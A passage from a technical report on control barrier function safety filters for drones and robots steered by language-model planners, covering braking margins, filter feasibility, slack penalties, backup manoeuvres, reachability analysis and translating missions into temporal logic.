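A filter that commands acceleration can't keep h = d − D, because ḣ = −s depends only on the present speed, which no acceleration can change instantly. So the barrier condition is already true or false before the filter chooses an acceleration.

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times one has to differentiate h before the command appears. If h is the distance to an obstacle, its relative degree is one when the command is a velocity and two when the command is an acceleration, because acceleration affects distance only through velocity. The braking barrier already contains the speed, so an acceleration command appears after differentiating once.

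A higher-order barrier deals with the problem in a more mechanical way. The engineer defines a second function,

$$\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h ,$$

which for h = d − D is the gap between the actual closing speed and the velocity-level limit. The filter then treats ψ as a barrier in its own right and enforces ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. Written out, this is

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \ge 0 ,$$

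and for a drone flying straight at the obstacle it becomes

$$b \ge (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,s - \alpha_1\alpha_2\,(d-D).$$

In the proof, the condition keeps ψ non-negative if it starts non-negative. Then ḣ ≥ −α₁h, so h also stays non-negative if it starts that way. Both functions therefore have to be non-negative at the start, and *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that only the intersection of the sets where h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0 is forward invariant. With α₁ = 2, a drone that is 4 metres from the keep-out zone and closing at 9 m/s is in a safe position but outside the intersection, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe.

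A higher-order barrier also doesn't account for the braking limit by itself. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, it requires a drone 4 metres from the zone and closing at 6 m/s to brake at 4 × 6 − 4 × 4 = 8 m/s². That exceeds the drone's limit of 5 m/s², although the braking barrier shows that 4.42 m/s² would be enough. Software could clip the command to the limit, but Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, warn that clipping a filtered command loses the formal guarantee. Relaxing the safety constraint to fit the limits also loses the guarantee.

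Limiting the closing speed s is a simple remedy. As long as ψ is not negative, the required braking is at most α₁s, so the drone can brake hard enough if s is at most a/α₁. For a = 5 m/s², the limit is 5 m/s with α₁ = 1 and 2.5 m/s with α₁ = 2.

Rahmadiansah tested a higher-order barrier with α₁ = α₂ = 2 in simulated flight at a fixed altitude, with acceleration limited to 2.5 m/s² on each horizontal axis. Without the filter, the drone entered a keep-out zone by up to 1.59 metres. With it, the drone came within about a millimetre of the zone but stayed outside, and the optimisation always had a solution. But the planned speed was only about 1 m/s. The filter includes an obstacle only once the drone is within 3.5 metres of its zone, and at that distance this barrier allows a closing speed of at least 4.6 m/s. Stopping from that speed along one axis would take 4.2 metres, which is more than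 the distance left.

In another test, Rahmadiansah lowered the acceleration limit to 0.5 m/s². The optimisation had no solution at 352 of the recorded time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into a zone, about as far as it had without any filter.

The acceleration of a quadrotor depends on its attitude, which the motors control by producing torques. Thrust appears in the second derivative of the distance, and torques appear only in the fourth. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, build a fourth-order barrier and let the filter choose the torques directly. They argue that if a filter changes only the position targets and leaves the attitude to a separate controller, the drone may not reach the attitude required by the safety constraint. Their method removes this mismatch, but the filter needs an accurate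 model of the whole vehicle and has to do work that an autopilot such as PX4 normally does.

### When a velocity-level barrier is good enough

Many drones accept velocity commands and already have a good controller for tracking them. For these drones, the simple barrier h = d − D can be sound even though its model of the drone is wrong. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues proved this under three conditions in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021). The velocity error must shrink exponentially at some rate λ. This rate must be greater than α, which means the drone corrects its velocity faster than the filter lets it approach the edge. The drone must also start with enough clearance to absorb its initial velocity error.

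A tracking controller may look fast enough and still violate the safety constraint. In one of their simulations, a point accelerates in proportion to its velocity error, with λ = 1 per second. It avoids two obstacles when α is 0.1 or 0.2 per second, but violates the constraint when α is 0.5 or 1. The failure at 0.5 is consistent with the theorem because the controller lags whenever the safe velocity changes, so its error doesn't shrink as the theorem requires.

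A short calculation gives the actual threshold. If the point flies straight at an obstacle and always aims for the highest permitted speed, its distance from the keep-out zone follows

$$\ddot h + \lambda\,\dot h + \alpha\lambda\,h = 0 .$$

This is the equation of a damped spring, and its solution overshoots zero if α is greater than λ/4. Here the threshold is 0.25 per second, which fits the simulation. For a tracking controller of this kind, α should therefore be at most a quarter of the tracking rate. The drone also has to brake at αs to follow the falling speed limit, so to stay within its braking limit, its closing speed must not exceed a/α.

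Molnar, Cosner and colleagues also flew a real racing drone around obstacles with α = 0.2 per second, and it reached its goal safely. A motion-capture system measured its position, and the software was given the obstacles' positions. With this α, a drone 4 metres from a keep-out zone may approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. The experiment supports the method for slow flight with good tracking, which covers a lot of indoor inspection work, but provides little evidence about fast flight.

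Papers sometimes claim a formal guarantee for a velocity-level filter without establishing these conditions. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation* (Naeem and Haque, 2026) enforces obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint on velocity and claims that this gives formal safety guarantees. In the paper's simulations, the drone still collided once in 100 flights to a fixed target and twice in 100 flights after a moving one. Without a speed limit, it had no collisions. The numbers are small, but they suggest the constraint sometimes required a speed the drone could not reach.

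### Margins for tracking error

A real quadrotor never tracks its commanded velocity exactly. If the actual closing speed can exceed the commanded speed by up to e, the barrier condition weakens to ḣ ≥ −αh − e, and h can fall as low as −e/α. With e = 0.2 m/s and α = 0.5 per second, the drone can enter the keep-out zone by up to 0.4 metres.

The engineer can enlarge D by 0.4 metres or subtract 0.2 m/s from the speed limit; both give the same inequality. A smaller α is easier to track but needs a larger margin, which is 1 metre for the same error when α = 0.2.

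*Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to other simplified models. It adds two terms to the barrier condition, one for tracking error and one for the difference between the simple model and the full vehicle. For h = d − D, both terms are constants, so they lower the permitted speed by a fixed amount. If the errors persist, the theorem still guarantees only that the vehicle stays within a slightly larger set than the intended one, so D must include a margin to cover the difference.

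### Margins for tilting and wind

The braking barrier needs a different correction, because a quadrotor can't brake until its thrust points at least partly away from the obstacle. The thrust direction is fixed to the body, so the whole drone has to rotate first. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (Shi, Wen and Liu, 2026) proved that the braking barrier therefore accepts some states from which the drone can't escape.

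If the angle between the thrust and the direction away from the obstacle is φ, and the drone rotates at up to ω, then it travels at least

$$\Delta d = \frac{\max\{0,\ \varphi-\pi/2\}\; s}{\omega}$$

before it can begin to slow down. Shi and colleagues measured ω = 3.05 radians per second for their simulated quadrotor. If such a drone is tilted 30° towards the obstacle, φ is 120°, and it needs 0.17 seconds before braking can begin. At 6 m/s, it covers about a metre in that time. In the worst case, with the thrust pointing straight at the obstacle, the loss is 2.6 metres at 5 m/s, but a drone would have to be lying on its side for that. The formula is a lower bound, since it leaves out the lag before the rotation starts and any acceleration towards the obstacle during the turn.

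A cautious filter gives no credit for braking during a turning time τ. Wind adds two more effects. If it can push the drone towards the obstacle with an acceleration of up to w, it increases the closing speed during the turn and weakens the braking afterwards. The distance needed to stop must then satisfy

$$s\tau + \tfrac12 w\tau^2 + \frac{(s+w\tau)^2}{2(a-w)} \;\le\; d-D .$$

This is a simplified form of Shi and colleagues' condition, and it makes sense only if a is greater than w. A turning time of 0.3 seconds is realistic for their drone. Rotating at 3.05 radians per second, the drone takes that long to go from a forward tilt of 25° to a backward tilt of 27°, which gives a deceleration of 5 m/s² at constant altitude. Shi and colleagues assume gust accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s². The table shows how these corrections lower the speed limit in the example.

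| Model of the drone | Highest permitted closing speed, 4 metres from the keep-out zone |
|---|---|
| Changes speed instantly, α = 2 per second | 8.00 m/s |
| Brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 6.32 m/s |
| Also needs 0.3 seconds to tilt | 5.00 m/s |
| Also faces gusts of up to 1.5 m/s² | 3.94 m/s |

Shi and colleagues tested their full barrier inside a model predictive controller in three simulated scenarios with moving obstacles and changing wind. The controller completed all 110 flights. When they replaced the full barrier with the plain braking barrier, the controller failed in 3 of 20 flights in one scenario and 5 of 20 in another. A barrier based on distance alone did better than the braking barrier, with success rates of 93% to 100% over larger sets of flights. At the short distances in these tests, it happened to limit the drone to much lower speeds.

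Larger margins are not always safer. In one scenario, a controller with a fixed worst-case margin had no feasible command from the first step and never reached the goal. When Shi and colleagues made their barrier stricter to remove a small exception from their proof, it failed in 45% of flights in one scenario and 65% in another. Their theorem shows that an escape exists from the current state, but it does not guarantee forward invariance, because the controller may not find a feasible command at the next step.

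### What the theorem assumes

The barrier theorem of Ames and colleagues has the following assumptions:

- The drone follows the control-affine model, and f and g are locally Lipschitz. This means that, near any state, a small change in the state changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The function h is continuously differentiable, and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the edge of the safe set.
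- At every state in a region X containing the safe set, some command in U satisfies the barrier condition.
- The controller u(x) is Lipschitz continuous and always chooses such a command.

If the drone starts in the safe set, it then stays there for as long as the equations of motion have a solution. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues assume separately that this solution exists for all time. Conversely, if some controller can keep the drone in a closed and bounded set whose edge meets the gradient condition, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α. The barrier condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set that the drone could stay in.

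The braking barrier does not quite meet the second assumption. At d = D, the slope of the square root is infinite, and the formula for the required braking divides by zero. The alternative barrier d − D − s²/(2a) avoids both problems, but its derivative does not depend on the command when the speed is zero. With either barrier, the software needs a separate rule for a drone that has stopped exactly at the edge.

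The last assumption is less of a problem for a language-model planner than it may seem. Each new plan can make the nominal command jump, so the filtered command may jump too. But the drone's position and velocity don't jump, so h doesn't either. If the barrier condition holds between the jumps, the bound h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) still holds when the plan changes.

A more serious gap is that the theorem requires the condition to hold at every instant, while a real filter checks it only when it updates the command. In *A Predictive and Sampled-Data Barrier Method for Safe and Efficient Quadrotor Control*, Gao, Shangguan and colleagues (2025) add terms to a higher-order barrier that keep the drone safe between updates. They tested the method in simulation. Position errors and command delays need their own margins, and having several obstacles makes it harder to show that an acceptable command exists.

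### Staying out of the zone and returning from it

A drone that leaves the safe set moves back toward it only if it is still within the region X, and the return can be slow. Suppose a gust pushes a drone half a metre into the keep-out zone, and the filter uses h = d − D with α = 1 per second. If the drone can follow the filter's velocity commands, it is at most 0.18 metres inside after one second and 0.07 metres after two. It keeps getting closer to the edge, but the filter doesn't guarantee that it will cross the edge within any fixed time.

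The drone is breaking the rule during those seconds. The guarantee that it will return is useful only if the keep-out zone D includes some free space around the obstacle. If D ends at the surface of a wall, the drone will already have hit the wall.

If a is the drone's true braking limit, the braking barrier can't return the drone to the safe set once it has left. At 6.5 m/s and 4 metres from the zone, the drone needs 4.2 metres to stop, so no command can keep it out. The barrier condition would require 5.3 m/s² of braking, which is more than the drone can produce.

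The engineer can keep some braking capacity in reserve by calculating the barrier with a = 4 m/s² for a drone that can brake at 5 m/s². The speed limit at 4 metres then falls to 5.66 m/s. If a gust pushes the closing speed up to 5.8 m/s, the filter requires braking of 4.24 m/s², and the drone can get back under the limit before it reaches the zone. Once the drone is inside the zone, the square root is no longer defined, and the filter needs another rule, such as flying straight outwards.

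## Checking that a safe command always exists

A barrier filter guarantees nothing when no command satisfies both its safety constraints and the drone's physical limits. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the filter has no command to send. The barrier theorem assumes that a suitable command always exists, but engineers often don't show that this assumption holds.

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes candidate barriers from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is non-negative only where the robot is not currently breaking a rule. It becomes a valid barrier once someone has shown that an acceptable command exists everywhere in its safe set. Anyone who treats a candidate as valid is assuming what they need to prove. In Kim's deliberately absurd example, a vehicle touching a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light counts as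 safe if one assumes that a safe controller exists for every position outside the wall.

### Too much speed, or the wrong barrier

*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) traces infeasibility to two causes. Either the safe set contains states that no controller could recover from, or the set is sound but the engineer has chosen an unsuitable h or α to describe it. Retuning h or α helps only in the second case.

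Both situations came up in the one-obstacle example. At 6 m/s, the higher-order barrier required more braking than the drone could produce, and a better barrier fixed that. At 6.5 m/s, the drone could no longer stop in time, whatever barrier was used.

Lin and colleagues give an example where retuning the gain does not keep the vehicle safe. Their simulated vehicle has limited acceleration and moves in a corridor, and its safe set depends only on position. With a gain of 4, the higher-order barrier condition becomes infeasible as the vehicle speeds towards a wall. Doubling the gain at that moment briefly restores feasibility, but the vehicle still leaves the corridor, as it would even if it braked as hard as it could from the start. The fix is to shrink the safe set so that the distance to the wall is always at least the braking distance.

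They also calculate how many times stronger the actuators would have to be to make a given set safe. For a set defined by position alone, their formula gives infinity, because no finite acceleration can instantly stop a drone that is crossing the edge.

In Kim's simulations, the collision rate depended strongly on the two gains of the higher-order barrier. A vehicle with an acceleration limit of 5 m/s² crossed a 10 by 10 metre area with ten obstacles, 100 times per setting. When both gains were 1 or 2, it never collided at any top speed from 1 to 5 m/s. At top speeds of 2 m/s or more, it collided in 30% to 33% of runs with gains of 3, and in 74% to 82% with gains of 5. The infeasibility rate, meaning how often the solver found no answer, never exceeded 8%. Infeasibility therefore can't explain most of the collisions, and a low count of infeasible steps is weak evidence of safety.

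### A feasibility test for one obstacle

Rahmadiansah gives a test that the filter can run before it solves the quadratic program. Let p and v be the drone's horizontal position and velocity, p_o the obstacle's centre and u the commanded acceleration. For h = d² − D², the higher-order barrier condition has the form a·u ≥ b, with

$$a = 2(p-p_o), \qquad b = -2\|v\|^2 - 2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(p-p_o)\cdot v - \alpha_1\alpha_2 h .$$

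If the drone can accelerate at up to u_max along each horizontal axis, the largest value that a·u can take is

$$\Gamma = u_{\max}\big(|a_x|+|a_y|\big).$$

An acceptable command exists exactly when Γ ≥ b.

The test shows why including an obstacle too late can be dangerous. Rahmadiansah's settings are a keep-out radius of 1.85 metres, both gains at 2 per second, an acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s², and a filter that ignores obstacles until the drone is within 3.5 metres of the keep-out zone. If the drone flies straight at the obstacle along one axis at 3 m/s, the barrier requires 0.90 m/s² of braking when the filter first includes the obstacle. At 4 m/s it requires 3.59 m/s², which the drone can't produce, although full braking would still stop it in 3.2 metres, before it reached the zone.

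In this example, the filter has a feasible command only at speeds up to about 3.6 m/s, but the theorem's starting conditions, h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0, hold up to 4.7 m/s. If a drone arrives at a speed between the two, the filter fails at its first step even though the starting conditions hold. For the drone at 4 m/s, the problem would be solved if the filter included the obstacle at 5 metres instead. The required braking would then start at 0.96 m/s² and peak at about 2 m/s².

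In Rahmadiansah's own simulations, the drone flew slowly enough to avoid this. The planned path led through the keep-out zone of the only obstacle on one course and through two of the three zones on the other. The applied command differed from the nominal one 26% of the time on the first course and 41% on the second. On the three-obstacle course, an acceleration limit of 0.75 m/s² was enough for a solution at every recorded step. The run at 0.5 m/s² failed, but it had the smallest tracking error of the series (0.40 metres, against 0.75 to 0.83) because the drone followed its path into the zones, so choosing the limit by tracking error would have led to the unsafe value.

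When Rahmadiansah raised the planned speed from 0.6 to 1.6 times the original, the filter still had a solution at every recorded step, but the control effort more than quadrupled. These results come from an idealised model with known, stationary obstacles. The paper assumes but does not prove recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step.

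If the solver finds no command, the simulation applies the nominal acceleration, clipped to the limit on each axis. Rahmadiansah states that this fallback does not extend the safety guarantee. It is also a poor emergency action, and braking would have been more sensible, because the nominal command was already taking the drone into the zone. That probably explains why the drone at 0.5 m/s² went about as deep as it had without a filter.

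### Obstacles and pursuers that leave no way out

A drone can pass the test for each obstacle separately and still have no acceptable command. Suppose it can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in any direction and is flying into a corner between two walls. The filter requires an acceleration of at least 4 m/s² away from each wall, and the two directions are 120° apart. The drone can meet either requirement alone, but to meet both it would have to accelerate straight out of the corner at 8 m/s², because only half of that acceleration acts in each required direction.

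If the constraints and limits are linear, the filter can detect such a conflict by solving a small linear program, as Rahmadiansah suggests, but this doesn't prevent the conflict. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) prevents it for a class of barriers by tightening each one according to the directions of the others. The method uses ξ, the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the unit vectors pointing away from the obstacles. In the corner, ξ is 0.5, so the drone can count on only 2.5 m/s² of braking against each wall and has to approach more slowly. If obstacles surround the drone, ξ can be zero, and the method no longer applies.

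*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) designs several barriers together so that they are compatible from the start. No general solution exists yet. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) calls handling several barriers, disturbances and input limits together an open research topic.

When an obstacle approaches, h falls even while the drone hovers, so the drone has to move away if h would otherwise fall faster than the filter allows. This can leave it with no safe command. For example, suppose a drone that can change speed instantly is in a dead-end corridor, 2 metres from the end wall's keep-out zone, and a pursuer's keep-out zone is 2 metres behind it and advancing at 3 m/s. With α = 0.5 per second, the wall constraint limits the drone's forward speed to 1 m/s, but the pursuer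 constraint requires at least 2 m/s, so no speed satisfies both.

With α = 1, the limits become "at most 2" and "at least 1", so a solution exists. But the free space between the wall and the pursuer shrinks by 3 metres every second. After a third of a second, less than 3 metres remain and the two conditions conflict again. No choice of α can keep the drone safe once it is in the corridor, so it needed to stay out.

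In open space, a faster attacker has the same effect. If the attacker flies at 15 m/s and the drone at up to 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by at least 5 m/s in a straight chase. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter has no solution once the gap falls below 10 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can treat this as a game in which the robot takes the safest actions available and the disturbance, here the attacker, takes the most dangerous ones. A drone 50 metres ahead is safe for the next eight seconds, but if the attacker can turn as well as the drone, no starting distance is safe forever. A less agile attacker may overshoot, which gives the drone a chance to dodge.

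### What slack does to the guarantee

Many filters avoid infeasibility by adding slack, a variable ε that lets the filter break the barrier condition at a cost. In Derajić's filters, the problem becomes

$$\min_{u\in U,\ \varepsilon\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2+\rho\,\varepsilon^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)-\varepsilon .$$

The drone's physical limits stay hard, and a solution always exists. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning barriers from recorded data, describes this kind of relaxation as one that applies "when strictly necessary". A small case shows that this isn't so. Let the nominal command be 0, let the drone be able to produce up to 5, and let safety require at least 4:

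$$\min_{u,\ \varepsilon}\ \tfrac12u^2+10\,\varepsilon^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u\ge 4-\varepsilon .$$

At the optimum, u = 4 − ε. Substituting this and setting the derivative to zero gives 20ε = 4 − ε, so ε = 4/21 ≈ 0.19 and u ≈ 3.81. The filter violates the constraint even though u = 4 is available, because the objective is 8 at the safe command and 7.62 at the unsafe one. Near ε = 0, the quadratic penalty grows only as ε², while the term for deviating from the nominal command falls roughly in proportion to ε.

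For a general nominal command u_nom, the slack is (4 − u_nom)/(1 + 2ρ). If the planner's command gives u_nom = −5, the slack rises from 0.19 to 0.43. The size of the violation therefore depends on how bad the planner's command is, a dependence the filter was supposed to remove.

Slack with a known upper bound still gives a weaker guarantee. If the slack ε never exceeds 0.19 m/s in a velocity-level filter with α = 0.5 per second, the drone can enter the keep-out zone by at most 0.38 metres, calculated the same way as for tracking error. *Power System CBFs* (2026) has a corollary on this effect for electricity grids and claims hard safety only when the slack is zero. *V-OCBF* reports slack close to zero throughout its experiments, but that result doesn't establish an upper bound on slack outside them.

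Engineers can also monitor the slack. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it as a signal for a supervisor, and *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the frequency and size of slack separately from actual violations. With a quadratic penalty, as Derajić notes, slack can be positive even when a safe command exists. A separate feasibility check shows whether a safe command exists.

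### Hard constraints, penalties and rankings

An engineer can make the violation smaller by raising the quadratic weight. In the example, raising it from 10 to 1,000 reduces the slack to 0.002, which a small margin can absorb. However, very large weights can cause numerical problems in the solver.

A linear penalty cε can remove the unnecessary violation completely, in which case it is called exact. In the example, one unit of slack lowers the rest of the objective by at most 4, so with any c above 4 the filter uses no slack and chooses u = 4. However, c has to exceed the largest possible reduction per unit of slack. If the nominal command is −5, c must be at least 9, and constraints that nearly conflict can require a far larger weight.

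| Treatment of the constraint u ≥ 4 | Command if the drone can reach 5 | Command if the drone can reach only 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 4 | None, so a fallback must take over |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 10 | 3.81 | 3 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 1,000 | 3.998 | 3 |
| Linear penalty, weight 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Linear penalty, weight 5 | 4 | 3 |

A hard constraint makes it obvious when no safe command exists, which is an advantage if the engineer has prepared a fallback. Replacing the constraint with a sufficiently large linear penalty on violations gives the same command whenever a safe one exists, and otherwise the command with the smallest violation. Minimizing the violation at that instant isn't always the best response, though, since a drone that can't brake in time might still be able to swerve.

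With several constraints, weighting produces compromises that nobody would choose deliberately, such as leaving the geofence a little and also flying a little too close to a person. Ranking the constraints avoids this, because the filter first minimises the violation of the most important one, holds that result fixed while it does the same for the next, and considers the nominal command last. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) similarly ranks two contradictory barriers for four-legged robots.

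Another option is to drop as few constraints as possible. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (2025) points out that finding the largest compatible subset is NP-hard, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the number of constraints grows. With four constraints, there are only 16 subsets to try. But the largest subset may be the wrong one to keep, because it could include three minor rules and leave out the one that protects a person. A later section discusses who should decide how the constraints are ranked.

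### Keeping a verified way out

These treatments cannot produce a safe command when none exists, but a filter can keep the drone out of any state from which it has not already verified an escape. This requires a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and a set of states where the drone can safely remain for as long as necessary, such as hovering in free space.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. A backup barrier derives h from a simulated evasive manoeuvre, as in Ames and colleagues' method. Model predictive shielding simulates one update of the nominal controller, followed by the backup. It passes the nominal command if that path is safe and otherwise switches to the backup. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time that the vehicle can follow the nominal controller before it has to switch to the backup, so it accepts every state that shielding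 accepts, and sometimes more.

Three designs, the backup barrier, shielding and gatekeeper, were compared in a simulated hallway with a side pocket where the robot could hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway came through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. All three designs kept the robot safe. With the backup barrier or shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, left when a later retreat was still possible, and reached its goal. Gatekeeper left the nominal command unchanged 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for shielding and 28.8% for the backup barrier. These are averages over only five trials, and the simulation requires a correct prediction of the obstacle's movements. The test did not cover an attacker that waits outside the pocket.

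The filter can simulate a list of waypoints that a language-model planner has finished, but not the model's future answers. Aerial versions of gatekeeper work well within this limit. In *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025), the software joins each new plan to a backup trajectory and commits to the combined path only if all of it is valid. Otherwise, the drone keeps following the previously committed path, which already ends in a safe set.

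*FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) applies a backup barrier to a real quadrotor with rotor limits. If the quadratic program has no solution, the drone can switch to the backup manoeuvre, provided the manoeuvre respects the rotor limits, varies smoothly with the state, reaches the terminal safe set, and stays clear of obstacles in the simulation.

### Reachable sets from recorded data

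*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that steers a ground robot. The filter relies on 600 recorded steps of commands and resulting movements, collected in an empty area, rather than on equations of motion for the robot.

In each cycle, GPT-4o receives the robot's position and heading, its laser distance readings and the distance to the goal. It returns the next three pairs of forward and turning speeds (five in a later experiment). If an obstacle is within a set distance, the filter predicts a reachable set for each step of the plan:

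$$\hat R_{j+1}=M_j\big(1\times(\hat R_j-x_j^*)\times(U_j-u_j^*)\big)+W+Z_L+Z_\epsilon .$$

M_j is a linear model fitted to the recordings around the planned state x* and command u*, and U_j is a tiny set around that command. The other terms enlarge the prediction to cover random disturbances (W), the linear model's errors on the recorded data (Z_L), and states that lie between recorded ones (Z_ε). The sets are zonotopes, symmetric shapes that take little computation to add together.

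A linear program then calculates a number v* for each predicted set and obstacle. The two overlap exactly when v* is at most 1. If they overlap, the filter works out how v* changes with each speed in the plan, shifts the speeds accordingly, brings them back within the robot's limits and checks again. (The published algorithm prints this shift with a minus sign, which would reduce v*. The second check means that a wrong shift costs a usable plan, not safety.)

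Every accepted plan must end with the robot at a standstill. If the filter finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with the previous safe one. The proof that a safe command always exists is by induction. The robot is safe at the start because it can remain stopped, and at each later step it has either a new safe plan or the rest of the old one, which the filter has already verified.

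Hafez and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house. They also drove a real JetRacer, a model car, around boxes while cameras tracked it. They report no collisions but don't give the number of runs. The reachability calculation took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. The language model could update its plan at most 1.5 times a second. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the TurtleBot3 covers 11 centimetres in 0.22 seconds, while a drone at 5 m/s would cover more than a metre.

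The comparison filter, AISF, looks only one step ahead. It took less computation than the reachability filter, but it needed to stay 0.5 metres from obstacles rather than 0.1 metres and still allowed some collisions. The comparison supports checking a whole plan up to a stop, but it gives little evidence of how that method would perform against a good barrier filter.

### When the old plan is no longer safe

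The induction depends on obstacles never moving and on the robot sensing them immediately. If a person steps onto the old path, the plan that was safe a second ago may lead the robot into them. Derajić describes the same difficulty in model predictive control, where the usual proof also reuses the previous plan. When new observations change the terminal safe set, successive sets have to be compatible with each other as well as individually safe.

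Instant sensing is a strong assumption even for the tested robot. Its laser readings were 5° apart, which leaves gaps of 17 centimetres at a distance of 2 metres, so it could miss a table leg. Hafez and colleagues note that a minimum detection distance, based on maximum speed and braking distance, can deal with limited sensing. The distance at which their filter starts checking also needs to account for speed and braking distance, or the filter may consider an obstacle too late.

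Data recorded in still air contains no examples of gusts, so W has to include them separately. The filter also estimates from the data how sharply the robot's behaviour can change between recorded states. A finite sample can miss the sharpest change, and then the predicted sets are too small.

Stopping is a better fallback for a multirotor than for most aircraft, but the drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so a complete fallback also needs a place to land. Stopping also doesn't make the drone any safer from a pursuer in a corridor.

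A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so the proof fails at its first step. The aircraft can circle instead of hovering, but at 15 m/s and a 30° bank the circle has a radius of about 40 metres, so every accepted plan would have to end beside a free area at least 80 metres across. Wind makes the reserved area larger. Each circle takes about 17 seconds, during which an aircraft that holds its bank in a 5 m/s wind drifts more than 80 metres. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) applies committed trajectories to vehicles of this kind, which move forward at a constant speed and have a limited turning rate.

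## Handling plans that cannot be carried out

A language model can produce a plan that no drone could carry out, or one that the drone in use can't. Asking the model again helps with only some of these plans. Engineers need to distinguish four problems, each of which shows up in a different place.

| Problem | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The output breaks the required format | A waypoint without an altitude | A parser rejects the reply |
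| The mission's requirements contradict each other | "Stay in the courtyard and reach the car park" | A solver finds no plan, even for a drone with unlimited speed and acceleration |
| The drone cannot fly the plan | Reach a point 200 metres away within 10 seconds | A solver finds no plan, but finds one if it ignores the drone's limits |
| The filter makes the plan safe but blocks it | A straight route through a tower | No error appears, but the drone stops getting closer to its goal |

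Format errors are the easiest to handle because ordinary software detects them at once, and an error report often lets the model correct itself, as in SwarmGPT. A contradiction and an unflyable plan look the same at first because in both cases the solver reports only that it found no solution. Solving the problem again without the drone's limits distinguishes them, since a contradiction will still have no solution.

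Of the plans that cannot be carried out, a blocked plan is the hardest to notice. The drone can satisfy every constraint by staying put, so nothing triggers a fallback, whereas the filter can report an error when no safe command exists.

### Translating the mission into logic

To find a contradiction before take-off, a solver needs the mission in a precise form. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements with times and distances. G[a,b] means that something must hold at every moment between a and b seconds, and F[a,b] means that it must hold at some moment in that interval. A third operator, U, means that one thing must hold until another happens. "Always avoid the obstacle and reach the goal within 20 seconds" becomes

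$$\varphi = G_{[0,T]}\,\neg R_o \;\wedge\; F_{[0,20]}\,R_g ,$$

where R_o is the obstacle region, R_g is the goal region and T is the length of the mission.

In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to translate instructions into formulas. They used 20,000 pairs of instructions and formulas, each with a reasoning trace added by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward valid syntax and similarity to the correct formula.

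On 4,000 new instructions, 98.0% of the model's formulas matched the reference exactly, compared with 45.2% without any training and 93.3% with training on the pairs alone. The paper reports the gain over 93.3% as 5.8 percentage points, but the difference between the two scores is 4.7. The paper attributes this gain to the reasoning traces, but the 93.3% model lacked both the traces and the reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

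The 45.2% figure comes from a very small model and does not show how a large 2026 model would perform without training. The remaining 2% error rate, about 80 wrong formulas in this test, matters more because a wrong formula may still be feasible, in which case no later feasibility check will catch it.

### Finding the conflict and choosing what to relax

Ping and colleagues' planner turns the formula into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. The continuous variables describe the drone's position, velocity and acceleration at each time step. The 0-or-1 variables record whether each part of the formula holds at that step. To satisfy F[0,20], for example, the variable for "in the goal region" must be 1 for at least one step from 0 to 20.

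If the program has no solution, the solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, where removing any one of them resolves that conflict. The software then traces each constraint back to the part of the formula it came from. In the paper's example, an obstacle lies between the drone and its goal. With a top speed of 5 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the drone can't fly around it in 20 seconds, and the software traces the conflict to the deadline.

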